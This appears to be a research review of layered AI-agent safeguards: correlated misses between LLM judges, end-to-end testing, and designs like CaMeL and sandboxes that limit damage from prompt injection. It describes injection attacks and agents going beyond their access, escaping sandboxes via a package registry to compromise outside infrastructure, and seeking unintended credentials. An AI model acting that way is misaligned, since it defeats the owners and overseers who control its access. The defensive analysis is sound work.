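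Safety engineers have long known that backup systems can fail together. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, warns that even a small common cause can dominate the risk. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a power cut also disables both barriers 0.5% of the time, the joint failure rate rises to about 0.51%, roughly fifty times as high. Two filters built on the same language model may also have a common cause of failure.

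### The joint miss rate of two layers

For two layers that inspect the same attacks, the share that both miss is exactly

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses on its own. The correlation between their misses, ρ (rho), is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the layers tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The square root converts the correlation into a share of attacks. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the variances of the two layers' results are p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂).

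Multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives p₁p₂, and the rest of the formula is the error in that estimate. The joint miss rate can never exceed that of the better layer, so adding a second layer that can only add blocks never makes the stack miss more of a fixed set of attacks, though it may help very little.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) includes a short proof that any positive correlation between two layers' failures makes both fail together more often than the product of their separate failure rates. The same correlation makes it less likely that at least one layer fails. This matters for false alarms because a stack usually blocks a harmless action if any layer flags it. Layers that flag the same harmless actions therefore block fewer of them in total than layers that flag different ones.

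### Rules and model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this correlation for safeguards that inspect an agent's actions before they take effect. The study used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to warrant blocking. One of the five safeguards was a rule layer, which compares the text of an action with 174 fixed patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). Each safeguard could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it, or refer it to a person. The figures in this table count a referral as a catch.

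| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint rate | Measured joint rate | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | About −0.02 |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | About 0.43 |

For the two judges, the formula gives 0.0518 = 0.0111 + ρ × 0.0943, so ρ is about 0.43. A company that multiplied the judges' miss rates would have expected about six dangerous actions to get past both, but 29 did. Adding the second judge still halved the misses, but adding the rule layer instead would have cut them by almost 90%.

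The other pairs followed the same pattern. The correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04 when Yang paired the rule layer with a judge, and between 0.15 and 0.60 when Yang paired two judges. The difference may arise because a rule layer matches fixed patterns while every judge interprets the action, but the study did not isolate the cause.

The low correlation between rules and judges is less certain than the high correlation between judges. Yang detected no correlation for the rule layer, but the rules and judges had too few misses in common to establish independence. The rule layer also came from Yang's own project, which had tuned it on one of the three collections of actions and added rules after seeing failures on another. It missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in those two collections and 53% in the third, which covers areas such as cloud services and databases.

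Yang also tried 558 risky commands collected by another team. The rule layer and three judges each missed more than half of them. The overlap between the rule layer's misses and the judges' was about midway between the level expected if they were independent and complete overlap. A company should therefore not expect a joint miss rate near 1.3% from its own rules and judges unless it has tested them on its own agents' actions.

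### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each of average strength for the stack, that would miss the same share of attacks. The formula is

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

where P is the measured joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so a company that pays for two layers gets the protection of one and a third. The rule layer and a judge score about 2.1. Scores above 2 are possible because two layers can share fewer misses than chance would predict. All four judges together were worth fewer than two layers.

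A layer that misses 1% of attacks and one that misses 50% together score 1.74, even if the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one missed. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score for each stack beside the measured one. A stack with a high score can also be unsafe. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks score 2, but a quarter of the attacks get through both.

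Using judges from different companies hardly helped. GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model were together equivalent to only 1.26 to 1.38 layers, depending on how Yang counted referrals.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar overlap in a different task. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, the nine votes carried as much information as about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The study tested sentence labelling rather than theft prevention, and it used a majority vote, whereas any single layer in a stack of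 defences can block an action. Still, the result makes it less likely that the overlap in Yang's study was specific to the actions tested there.

### What a new layer adds

Vendors and researchers usually report how well a safeguard performs on its own. To test whether that predicts how much the safeguard adds to a stack, Yang took each of the four possible stacks of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that the stack missed but an added layer caught. The table shows the totals across the four stacks, and this time a referral to a person counts as a miss.

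| Added layer | Missed on its own | Extra actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the fourth judge had similar miss rates, but adding the judge improved the stack only a quarter as much as adding the rule layer did. The extra cloud rules improved the rule layer by a fifth but didn't improve the stack, because the judges were already catching the actions those rules covered. A developer who tested only the rule layer would have considered the update a success.

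The forbidden list missed most attacks but caught a few that three judges had let through. The full rule layer caught far more, so these catches do not make the list a good choice. But a layer's score when tested alone, whether good or poor, is not enough to decide whether to include it.

### When a safeguard refers an action to a person

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, while no other safeguard referred more than 17. It missed only 1.4% of the actions if referrals count as catches, which makes it by far the most accurate safeguard. Its miss rate rises to 9.8%, similar to the others, if referrals count as misses.

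Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether referrals to a reviewer counted as catches, and counting them always favoured GPT-5.5. For example, of the 21 actions that GPT-5.5 seemed to catch and the three Claude judges missed, GPT-5.5 blocked only 13. It referred the other eight to a reviewer who did not exist in the experiment.

Which count is right depends on what the reviewer does. In the study of approval prompts that Willison reported, most testers failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command. With reviewers like that, most referred actions would go ahead, so counting them as misses would be more accurate. The other count might be right if the reviewers are a security team with enough time and information. A company can find out which count fits its case by including its own reviewers in the test.

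### Separate tests and the assembled stack

Yang ran every safeguard on the same recorded actions, which is what the joint-miss formula requires. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that researchers often attack each safeguard separately and then compare the results, which answers a different question. They distinguish three questions:

- Are the same harmful requests achievable against both safeguards, if the attacker can tailor a separate attack to each?
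- Do both safeguards miss the same input?
- How often does an attacker defeat the assembled stack?

Testing safeguards separately can give a different result from testing them together. An attacker might get burglary instructions past a filter with one message and past a guard model with another, even though the filter would have stopped the second message and the guard model the first. The request then succeeds against each safeguard separately, but neither message would get past both.

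Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, and repeated the tests on Llama 2. The safeguards were two filters for unusual text, a guard model that classifies requests and answers, two detectors that read the model's internal activity, a standing instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that runs several altered copies of a request and takes a majority vote. An automated attacker that adapted to the safeguards attempted 100 harmful requests three times in each setup.

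When the attacker faced each safeguard separately, the results for any two safeguards other than the guard model had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, so most of the correlation was present before any safeguard was added and does not show that the safeguards share weaknesses.

On shared inputs, one filter and one detector had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any of the 800 attack messages. Four of the seven safeguards left almost every message and answer unchanged. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the unprotected model on the same messages, which immediately shows that such safeguards do nothing.

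The full stack was tested directly, and the results were compared with an estimate based on separate tests of each safeguard. For attacks, the estimate is the share of requests that every safeguard failed to stop when tested alone. For harmless requests, it is the share that at least one safeguard refused.

| Vicuna-7B | Estimate from separate tests | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, six safeguards without the guard model | 47% | 57% |
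| Attack success, all seven safeguards | 2% | 2% |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |

The separate tests made the six-layer stack look stronger than it was and understated its drawbacks. The best of the six safeguards allowed 65% of attacks on its own, so adding the other five reduced attack success by about seven percentage points, less than half of the estimated reduction. None of the four pairs of safeguards tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair.

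Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the attacks probably explains part of it too. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests against unprotected Vicuna, and separate runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the joint-miss formula, two such runs would both succeed on only about 67% of requests (0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26). An estimate based on the overlap between separate runs would therefore show a seven-point drop even if both safeguards did nothing, which is another reason to distrust such estimates.

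The false refusals are better evidence of interaction between the safeguards, because the harmless requests involved no search for an attack and the result was the same in all three runs. Of 100 harmless requests, the assembled stack refused 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The standing instruction and the altered copies both change what the model receives, and together they led to refusals that neither caused separately. Vicuna without safeguards refused 8% of the same 100 requests. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests in a second set, chosen to reveal excessive refusal.

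The seven safeguards often refused the same harmless requests, which limited the total number refused. In separate tests, at least one safeguard refused 60% of these requests, compared with the 81% expected if their refusals had been independent. When the safeguards were combined, their interaction raised the refusal rate above 81%, so users lost the benefit of this overlap.

With Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the six-layer stack again allowed more attacks than estimated (6.3% instead of 1.3%). None of the 300 attempted attacks on the full stack succeeded, but it also refused every harmless request in both sets, so it would be useless in practice.

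### Why safeguards fail on the same tasks

Two safeguards that share no flaw can still fail together more often than their separate miss rates suggest, because some tasks are easier for an attacker than others. Suppose half of all attacks are easy and half are hopeless. Two filters each miss 20% of the easy attacks and none of the hopeless ones, and their misses among the easy attacks are independent. Each filter then misses 10% of all attacks, and multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%. But both filters miss 4% of the easy attacks, which is 2% of all attacks.

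Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty by how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model. For pairs without the guard model, difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation on Vicuna but only 34% on Llama 2. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on how referrals are counted and which other safeguards are used to rate an action's difficulty. In Kohli's sentence tasks, difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and the accuracy of independent judges, or 13.5% with finer categories. These percentages measure slightly different things and vary too much to support a general figure.

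The reason two judges fail together affects the remedy, though not how many attacks get through. If they learned the same mistake, a developer can replace one with a judge trained differently. If the dangerous action looks harmless to anyone who reads its text, the developer needs a safeguard with access to other information, such as the company's payment records.

Difficulty also depends on the safeguard. In Yang's main data, actions that were hard for judges were not especially hard for the rule layer. But in the other team's commands, shared difficulty accounted for most of the overlap between rules and judges.

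### How far the results apply to agents

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested models that gave one answer to one message. Their attacker wanted harmful text, so the attack was complete once the model produced it. Someone attacking an agent usually needs it to take a further step, such as sending a file, which permission limits can still block. The study also did not test prompt injection, and its two models are far weaker than current ones.

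An agent's safeguards may overlap less than the seven in the study because they examine different things. For example, a filter reads the incoming email, while a mail service checks the recipient's address. But an agent also passes text through summaries, memories and other agents, which gives its safeguards more opportunities to affect one another. The percentages from Vicuna are therefore a poor guide to the office assistant, and testing the assembled system matters at least as much for an agent as it does for Vicuna.

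The method also works only when safeguards sometimes fail. The guard model blocked almost every attack, so its correlation with other safeguards was close to zero regardless of any weaknesses they shared. A developer with strong safeguards would need a very large number of attacks to measure how their failures overlap.

### Attackers who adapt

The dangerous actions in Yang's study were fixed before the test and no attacker adapted, so the joint miss rates describe those actions, not the best an attacker could do. This limits even the encouraging result for rules and judges, where seven of the 560 actions (1.3%) got past both safeguards. An attacker who found one of those seven could reuse it and might then succeed almost every time.

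*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) report that adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. A low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that defences would stop a determined attacker, whether the test covers one layer or the whole stack.

Even an adaptive test measures defences only against the attackers it includes. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study allowed 3% of attacks from their main attacker. A second attacker, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts, got past it 19% of the time. That attacker succeeded on only 22% of requests even when the model had no safeguards, so the guard model seems to have given little protection against it. A company that had tested only against the main attacker would have chosen the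 guard model as its most valuable layer.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for controls that check an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the control's policy and adapts to it. Testers record how many harmful actions get through, how much useful work the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval, and how much the control slows it down. In June 2026 the paper said it was unknown whether such controls would hold against a strong attacker of this kind.

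### The case for end-to-end evaluation

An end-to-end evaluation tests whether an attacker reaches the final goal against the assembled system. Its main advantage is that it measures the risk a deployer faces. If the office assistant sends out the salary letter, the owner is harmed even if the filter usually works. The test includes interactions between layers, the order in which they run and the behaviour of any human reviewer, so evaluators don't have to assume that the layers fail independently.

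*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and leave out parts of the stack such as access controls and monitoring after release. It recommends a separate judgement for each major way a company offers a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. The report concerns biological weapons, but the same reasoning applies to agents, since a model behind a strict mail server poses different risks from the same model with unrestricted internet access.

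One disadvantage of testing the whole stack is the amount of testing required. If 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%, and only for that attacker. Seven safeguards can form 127 different combinations, even ignoring their order. A change to one layer can also make earlier results obsolete.

Such a change may happen without the company knowing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of these, only the model name recorded with each response showed the switch. Developers who do not keep that record may not realise they have tested two systems.

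A final success rate is also less useful than stage-level rates for deciding what to repair, and it can hide a weak layer. The full stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna allowed only 2% of attacks, but it allowed 57% without the guard model. The company would have depended almost entirely on the guard model, which a different attacker could get past far more often.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports a similar contrast in an agent. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted the attacker's action in 84% of attacks, but a fixed check outside the model let only 7.7% through. The 7.7% rate fairly measures that system's risk under the test's fixed attacks, but it would badly mislead a developer who moved the same model to a product without the check.

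A low final rate can also hide partial harm. In *Weighing the Envelope*, Han (2026) gave an agent a malicious tool that it needed for its task. Adding a label with an instruction to inspect the tool first greatly reduced the number of fully successful attacks, but 76.1% of runs still involved what Han calls local leakage. Han therefore separates four outcomes: the model refuses, malicious content gets partly through, another safeguard intercepts the attack, or the attack succeeds. Aljumaily and colleagues also score the worst action in each attack from 0 to 10, since a false sentence in a report is less serious than a changed setting on industrial equipment.

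The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists tests of individual safeguards and tests of all of them combined as acceptable evidence. Tests of single layers are easy enough to repeat while a developer is choosing and repairing safeguards, and Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways before measuring the assembled stack. The end-to-end result should count for more in the decision to release an agent, because estimates from separate layers have been wrong about both security and false refusals. Developers can still learn something about individual layers by repeating the end-to-end test with the strongest one switched off. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this and found that the other six layers contributed little.

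## Limiting the damage when a refusal fails

Even well-tested layers of defence will let some attacks through. Many security engineers therefore plan for an agent that already obeys the attacker, and try to make the later steps of the attack impossible or harmless. NVIDIA states this principle as "Assume prompt injection". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares an agent's model to a computer's user. An operating system should stay secure whatever its user does, and likewise an agent's safeguards should work even if an attacker controls the model. The paper also assumes that the attacker knows the agent's source code and default settings, so the safeguards can't rely on secrecy.

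### The case for assuming compromise

The argument for this principle has four premises:

1. Some hostile text will reach the model and get past its refusals.
2. The model's output does damage only by causing an action, such as sending a file.
3. Software outside the model can check each action, and hostile text cannot alter the check.
4. The check can tell harmful actions from the ones the owner needs.

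If all four hold, a developer can prevent the damage without preventing the compromise.

Limiting the damage means assuming that some attacks will succeed, even if successes are rare. No injection succeeded against recent Claude models in Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode, but a single success against an agent with wide access could expose everything the agent can reach. Damage from theft or payments requires an action, but a misleading summary does harm as soon as the owner believes it.

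Whether hostile text can alter the check depends on how the check is built. GitHub Copilot's check was vulnerable because Copilot could edit the file that contained its own approval settings.

The hardest condition to meet is that the check can recognise harmful actions. A rule can block an outside address, but forwarding a timetable can be helpful or a leak, depending on whether the owner or a stranger asked for it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* similarly notes that least privilege restricts what an agent can do but doesn't check whether an action suits the current task.

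### How the main controls work

Least privilege limits an agent to the tools, files and accounts it needs. A developer can set these limits once or narrow them for each task, so that an assistant summarising mail can't send any or open the payroll folder. Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, which gives a thief less time to use them. Most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked a day later, whereas tokens that expired after an hour would have been useless by then.

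An agent can also find credentials that nobody meant it to use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and, with no attacker involved, began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates untrusted text from the part of the agent that plans actions. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two language models. In an email agent, for example, the first model turns the owner's request into a plan, written as a short program, without reading any emails. The program stores the emails' content in variables, which it can pass between tools without showing the content to the first model. A second, quarantined model reads the emails and extracts what the plan needs, such as a date. A hostile email can make the second model return the wrong date, but it can't add a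 step to the plan.

Systems of this kind also attach labels to data. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, one label records whether the data is trusted and another records who may read it. Text made from two sources may go only to people who can read both:

readers(new text) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2)

If the owner and the payroll manager can read the salary letter, and the whole team can read the timetable, a note that draws on both may go only to the owner and the payroll manager. The software checks these permissions before each tool call. It allows a message if every recipient may read the contents, or if the decision to send it came from trusted text alone.

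A sandbox stops hostile code from damaging the rest of the machine or installing malware on it. Its weak point is any outside service that the code can still reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes what agents did during internal training and evaluation with some of the models' own safeguards switched off. The agents had access to a package registry, a service from which programs download software components, and used it to make arbitrary internet requests and communicate between separate sandboxes. They then compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, all without an outside attacker. The paper warns that large, general-purpose services make containment hard to build, though it does not conclude that containment is hopeless.

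Limits on outgoing data block a theft at its last step. A mail service can reject unapproved recipients, and an application can remove web addresses from the model's answers. In both EchoLeak and the Claude Cowork case, data could leave through an approved destination, so the list of approved destinations has to be specific. Companies can also hide a unique string, called a canary token, in a sensitive file and raise an alarm if it appears in outgoing text, though by then the agent has already read the file.

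Memory controls prevent one successful injection from affecting later sessions. NVIDIA recommends filtering text before the agent saves it, recording where it came from, and letting users view and delete what the agent remembers. These measures do not prevent theft during the first session.

Human approval of sensitive actions helps where a fixed rule can't, because a person can judge whether the owner wanted the action.

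### One hostile email and the office assistant

Suppose the office assistant has all of the controls above, and its owner asks it to find the new meeting time in the morning's mail and send it to the team. A stranger's email gets past the filter, and the model that reads it follows every instruction in it.

| What the email demands | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Send the salary letter to an outside address | The plan has no such step, the letter's label excludes the outsider, and the mail service rejects the address |
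| Find a supplier's password and place an order | The assistant's account cannot open the file that contains the password |
| Run an attached program | The program runs in a sandbox without access to the owner's files |
| Remember to copy future letters to the stranger | Saving to memory needs the owner's approval |
| Report that the meeting is on Friday, when it is really on Thursday | Nothing, unless the owner spots the mistake |

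The false meeting time gets through because sending a meeting time to the team is the task. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* calls this a data-flow attack, in which the attacker feeds a wrong value into a legitimate process. The other demands are control-flow attacks, which try to change what the agent does. Approval may not help with the false time, since Friday looks as plausible as Thursday. The assistant could check the organiser's calendar, but that would help only if the organiser has updated it.

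### What strict limits cost

The main objection to such limits is that they remove what makes agents useful, which is their ability to read something new and decide what to do about it. If an owner says "do what Maria asks in her email", no model can plan the task before reading the email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that most cannot support tasks that depend on content the agent reads during the task.

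Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary widely. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL stopped every attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent completed only 30% of its tasks when nobody was attacking. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss as "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The choice of model probably explains much of the difference, because CaMeL's planner has to write a working program without seeing the data, and GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model.

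*CapLite* (November 2026), a study of agents built on small models, provides the clearest comparison. It measures usefulness as the share of tasks an agent completes while under attack, and uses tokens to estimate the amount of computation.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 0 | 29% | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | About the same | 93,700 |
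| DRIFT | 214 | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| Progent | 676 | 40.6% | 63,400 |

CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. The three looser defences let through many more, but completed 6 to 12 percentage points more tasks. CapLite used fewer tokens than an agent with no defence (28,000), while CaMeL used more than three times as many.

Damianakis and Psounis note that CaMeL's protection also depends on a trustworthy request and correct policies. Information can still leak through side channels, such as the timing of the agent's actions, or through a series of steps that are each permitted. For example, an assistant might be allowed to copy a figure into a shared document and to send that document to a partner company.

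### The promptware survey's ratings

Brodt and colleagues rated countermeasures for the stages of their kill chain by how much they reduce usability, how hard they are to install and how much upkeep they need. The ratings are their own judgements, not measurements. This table gives a selection.

| Countermeasure | Stage | Loss of usability | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for injections | Initial access | Low | High |
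| Separating instructions from data, as in CaMeL | Initial access | High | Medium |
| Training against known jailbreaks | Refusal bypass | Low | High |
| Regular memory resets | Persistence | High | Low |
| User approval | Persistence and final action | Medium | Low |
| Least-privilege tool access | Lateral movement | Medium | Medium |
| Checking actions against the user's intent | Final action | Low | Low |
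| Sandboxing | Final action | High | Low |
| Canary tokens | Final action | Low | Low |

Filters and training against known jailbreaks plausibly need more upkeep than a sandbox, because they have to be updated as new attacks appear, whereas a sandbox works the same way whatever the attacker writes.

Brodt and colleagues conclude that every countermeasure that prevents an attack outright, instead of making it less likely, significantly reduces usability. But their scheme classes only separation and sandboxing purely as prevention, and it rates the usability loss from a third countermeasure, programmable policies, anywhere from low to high depending on how strict the policy is. They also define a high loss of usability as the result of hard constraints on what a system can do, so a strict control rates badly almost by definition. Some of their low ratings for usability loss look optimistic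 too, because Liu and colleagues' auditor, which makes a check similar to one rated low, wrongly blocked 6–8% of legitimate actions.

The survey found no countermeasures against reconnaissance by a compromised model, only three each against remote control and lateral movement, and seven against the final action.

### Three defences for web agents

A browser agent is harder to restrict than an email assistant. The effect of a "send email" tool is obvious, but a click could delete a project or open a menu, depending on the page. The page also mixes the site's own text with strangers' comments. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. On 17 tasks, the commercial models it needed cost $5.40, or up to $18.37 with extra checks for manipulated pages.

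*Prismata*, from July 2026, instead limits the agent to the buttons and links its task requires. A model judges each one using only the user's request and the nested page elements around it, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. A second check reads those elements from the outermost inward and stops at any sign of outsiders' content, such as the heading "Reviews". Ordinary software then hides or disables whatever the task doesn't need. The design relies on outsiders' text rarely surrounding a button without warning, which happened with 94 of 90,408 pieces of outsiders' text sampled from real pages.

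In tests with three kinds of hostile pop-up, Prismata reduced the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% and raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 4.5% to 23.0%. When there was no attack, the defence lowered task completion from 29.9% to 26.6%. Model costs rose by about 47%, and the total time spent on model requests rose to about two and a half times the original, although some requests ran in parallel. The agent used a small model and failed most tasks even without the defence, so the loss of usefulness might differ for a more capable agent.

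Prismata does not stop attacks that stay within the task. If a user asks for the best-reviewed product, the agent has to read the reviews, and fake ones can mislead it. It also does not cover hostile instructions inside images.

Untrusted content masking, also from July 2026, hides every untrusted part of the page behind a placeholder such as "user comment". If the agent needs information from a comment, it queries a quarantined model, which can return only a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. None of these can carry an instruction to visit a hostile site. On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On a working copy of GitLab, they failed some tasks that required free text, but completed them when the user could approve the text before it reached the agent. None of the strengthened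 attacks succeeded.

The guarantee requires an honest site owner and correct labels on the page. When a model was used to find the untrusted parts, it missed none on Reddit, but on GitLab 8.5% of the element groups in the comparison were untrusted ones it had missed, and an agent would have seen their text. Masking also does not prevent wrong answers. If the agent has to choose one project from several, an attacker can make the quarantined model identify the wrong one, and the agent will act on it.

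*ceLLMate*, a browser sandbox from December 2025, assumes that the attacker fully controls the agent. It checks the requests that the browser sends to a website's server rather than the agent's clicks, because "place order" is the same request whichever button triggered it. Each site publishes a list of its requests and what they do. Before the agent starts, a model selects the permissions the task needs, based only on what the user asked for, and the user confirms them. The sandbox blocks any request outside those permissions. The permissions need careful wording because an agent that may place an order under $50 could place two at $49 each, unless the rule also limits the number of orders.

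These checks slowed browsing by 7–15%. In a test of the selection step, three leading models chose the right permissions for at least 94% of tasks. When they made errors, they gave the agent either too few permissions to finish the task or more than it needed.

The ceLLMate sandbox blocked 12 scripted attacks on GitLab, all of which required actions that the task did not permit. The same benchmark has nine attacks on a copy of Reddit, mostly phishing and harassment. The researchers left these out because posting a comment is a legitimate action. ceLLMate does not check the text of comments, so an agent with permission to comment can still post a link to a fake login page.

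### Counting requests for approval

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, published in February 2026, offers another answer to the objection that restrictions make agents less useful. Earlier studies compared how many tasks restricted and unrestricted agents could complete without human help. But a careful company would make the unrestricted agent ask for approval before every consequential action, and the studies didn't count the human work those requests would require.

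The table gives the study's counts for agents built on o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. FIDES is a design like CaMeL, except that its planner can read untrusted text, after which consequential actions need approval. Prudentia, the study's own agent, builds on FIDES by giving the planner the rules, so that it can look for a way to do the task without breaking them.

| Agent | Approvals needed in all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
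|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels on data | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

By this measure, restrictions made the agent more useful, because they let it do more without supervision. On WASP, the browser benchmark, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack diverted it. WASP's tasks suit this approach, since an agent can upvote a post without reading it.

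Prudentia can also ask the owner to endorse a document before the agent reads it. If an email contains ten jobs, the owner approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves the owner effort, but if they overlook a hostile job in the email, the agent carries it out without asking again.

The study assumes that people reject every hostile request that reaches them. Security therefore depends on people paying attention wherever the rules require their approval. The study also excludes jailbreaks, direct injection and tampered tools.

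### Approval fatigue

People often approve requests without reading them, and seem to read less carefully as requests accumulate. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported in March.

The experiment with paid testers is better evidence of fatigue. Only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six of the 116 it missed, so also requiring their approval would have added almost no protection.

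The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to publish figures that made manual approval look bad, since it was replacing manual approval as the default. But the decline during sessions is consistent with fatigue.

Frequent permission prompts can also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

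Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, but the gap suggests that they do consider a request when it is infrequent and important. Asking users only about actions that the system's rules can't settle, as Prudentia does, should therefore lead to better decisions.

Replacing the person with a classifier creates a different problem, because the classifier can misjudge what the user agreed to. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had allowed, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having accepted it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems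 themselves.

### What refusals still contribute

Tight permissions still allow harmful actions that look like ordinary work, such as posting a phishing link in a permitted comment. A rule that allows comments cannot stop this, but a model that processes the text may refuse to post it. *ceLLMate* treats the model's training as the fallback wherever no rule applies. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* makes a similar division, in which training covers goals that the model recognises as harmful and authorisation covers harmful goals that it does not. Leaking a timetable belongs to the second group because forwarding one looks harmless to the model.

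Refusals also leave less for other controls to stop. When a model ignores an injection, there is no approval prompt that a tired owner might accept, and no attempt to exploit gaps in the sandbox. The agents that escaped through the package registry were running with some of their models' safeguards off, so the sandbox had to contain behaviour that those safeguards might have prevented.

None of these defences protects third parties from the agent's own user. CaMeL, Prismata, content masking, ceLLMate and Prudentia all derive what the agent may do from the user's request, so they depend on that request being honest. If the user is the attacker, CaMeL will protect the attacker's plan from interference by other parties, and the model's refusal is the only safeguard within the agent itself.
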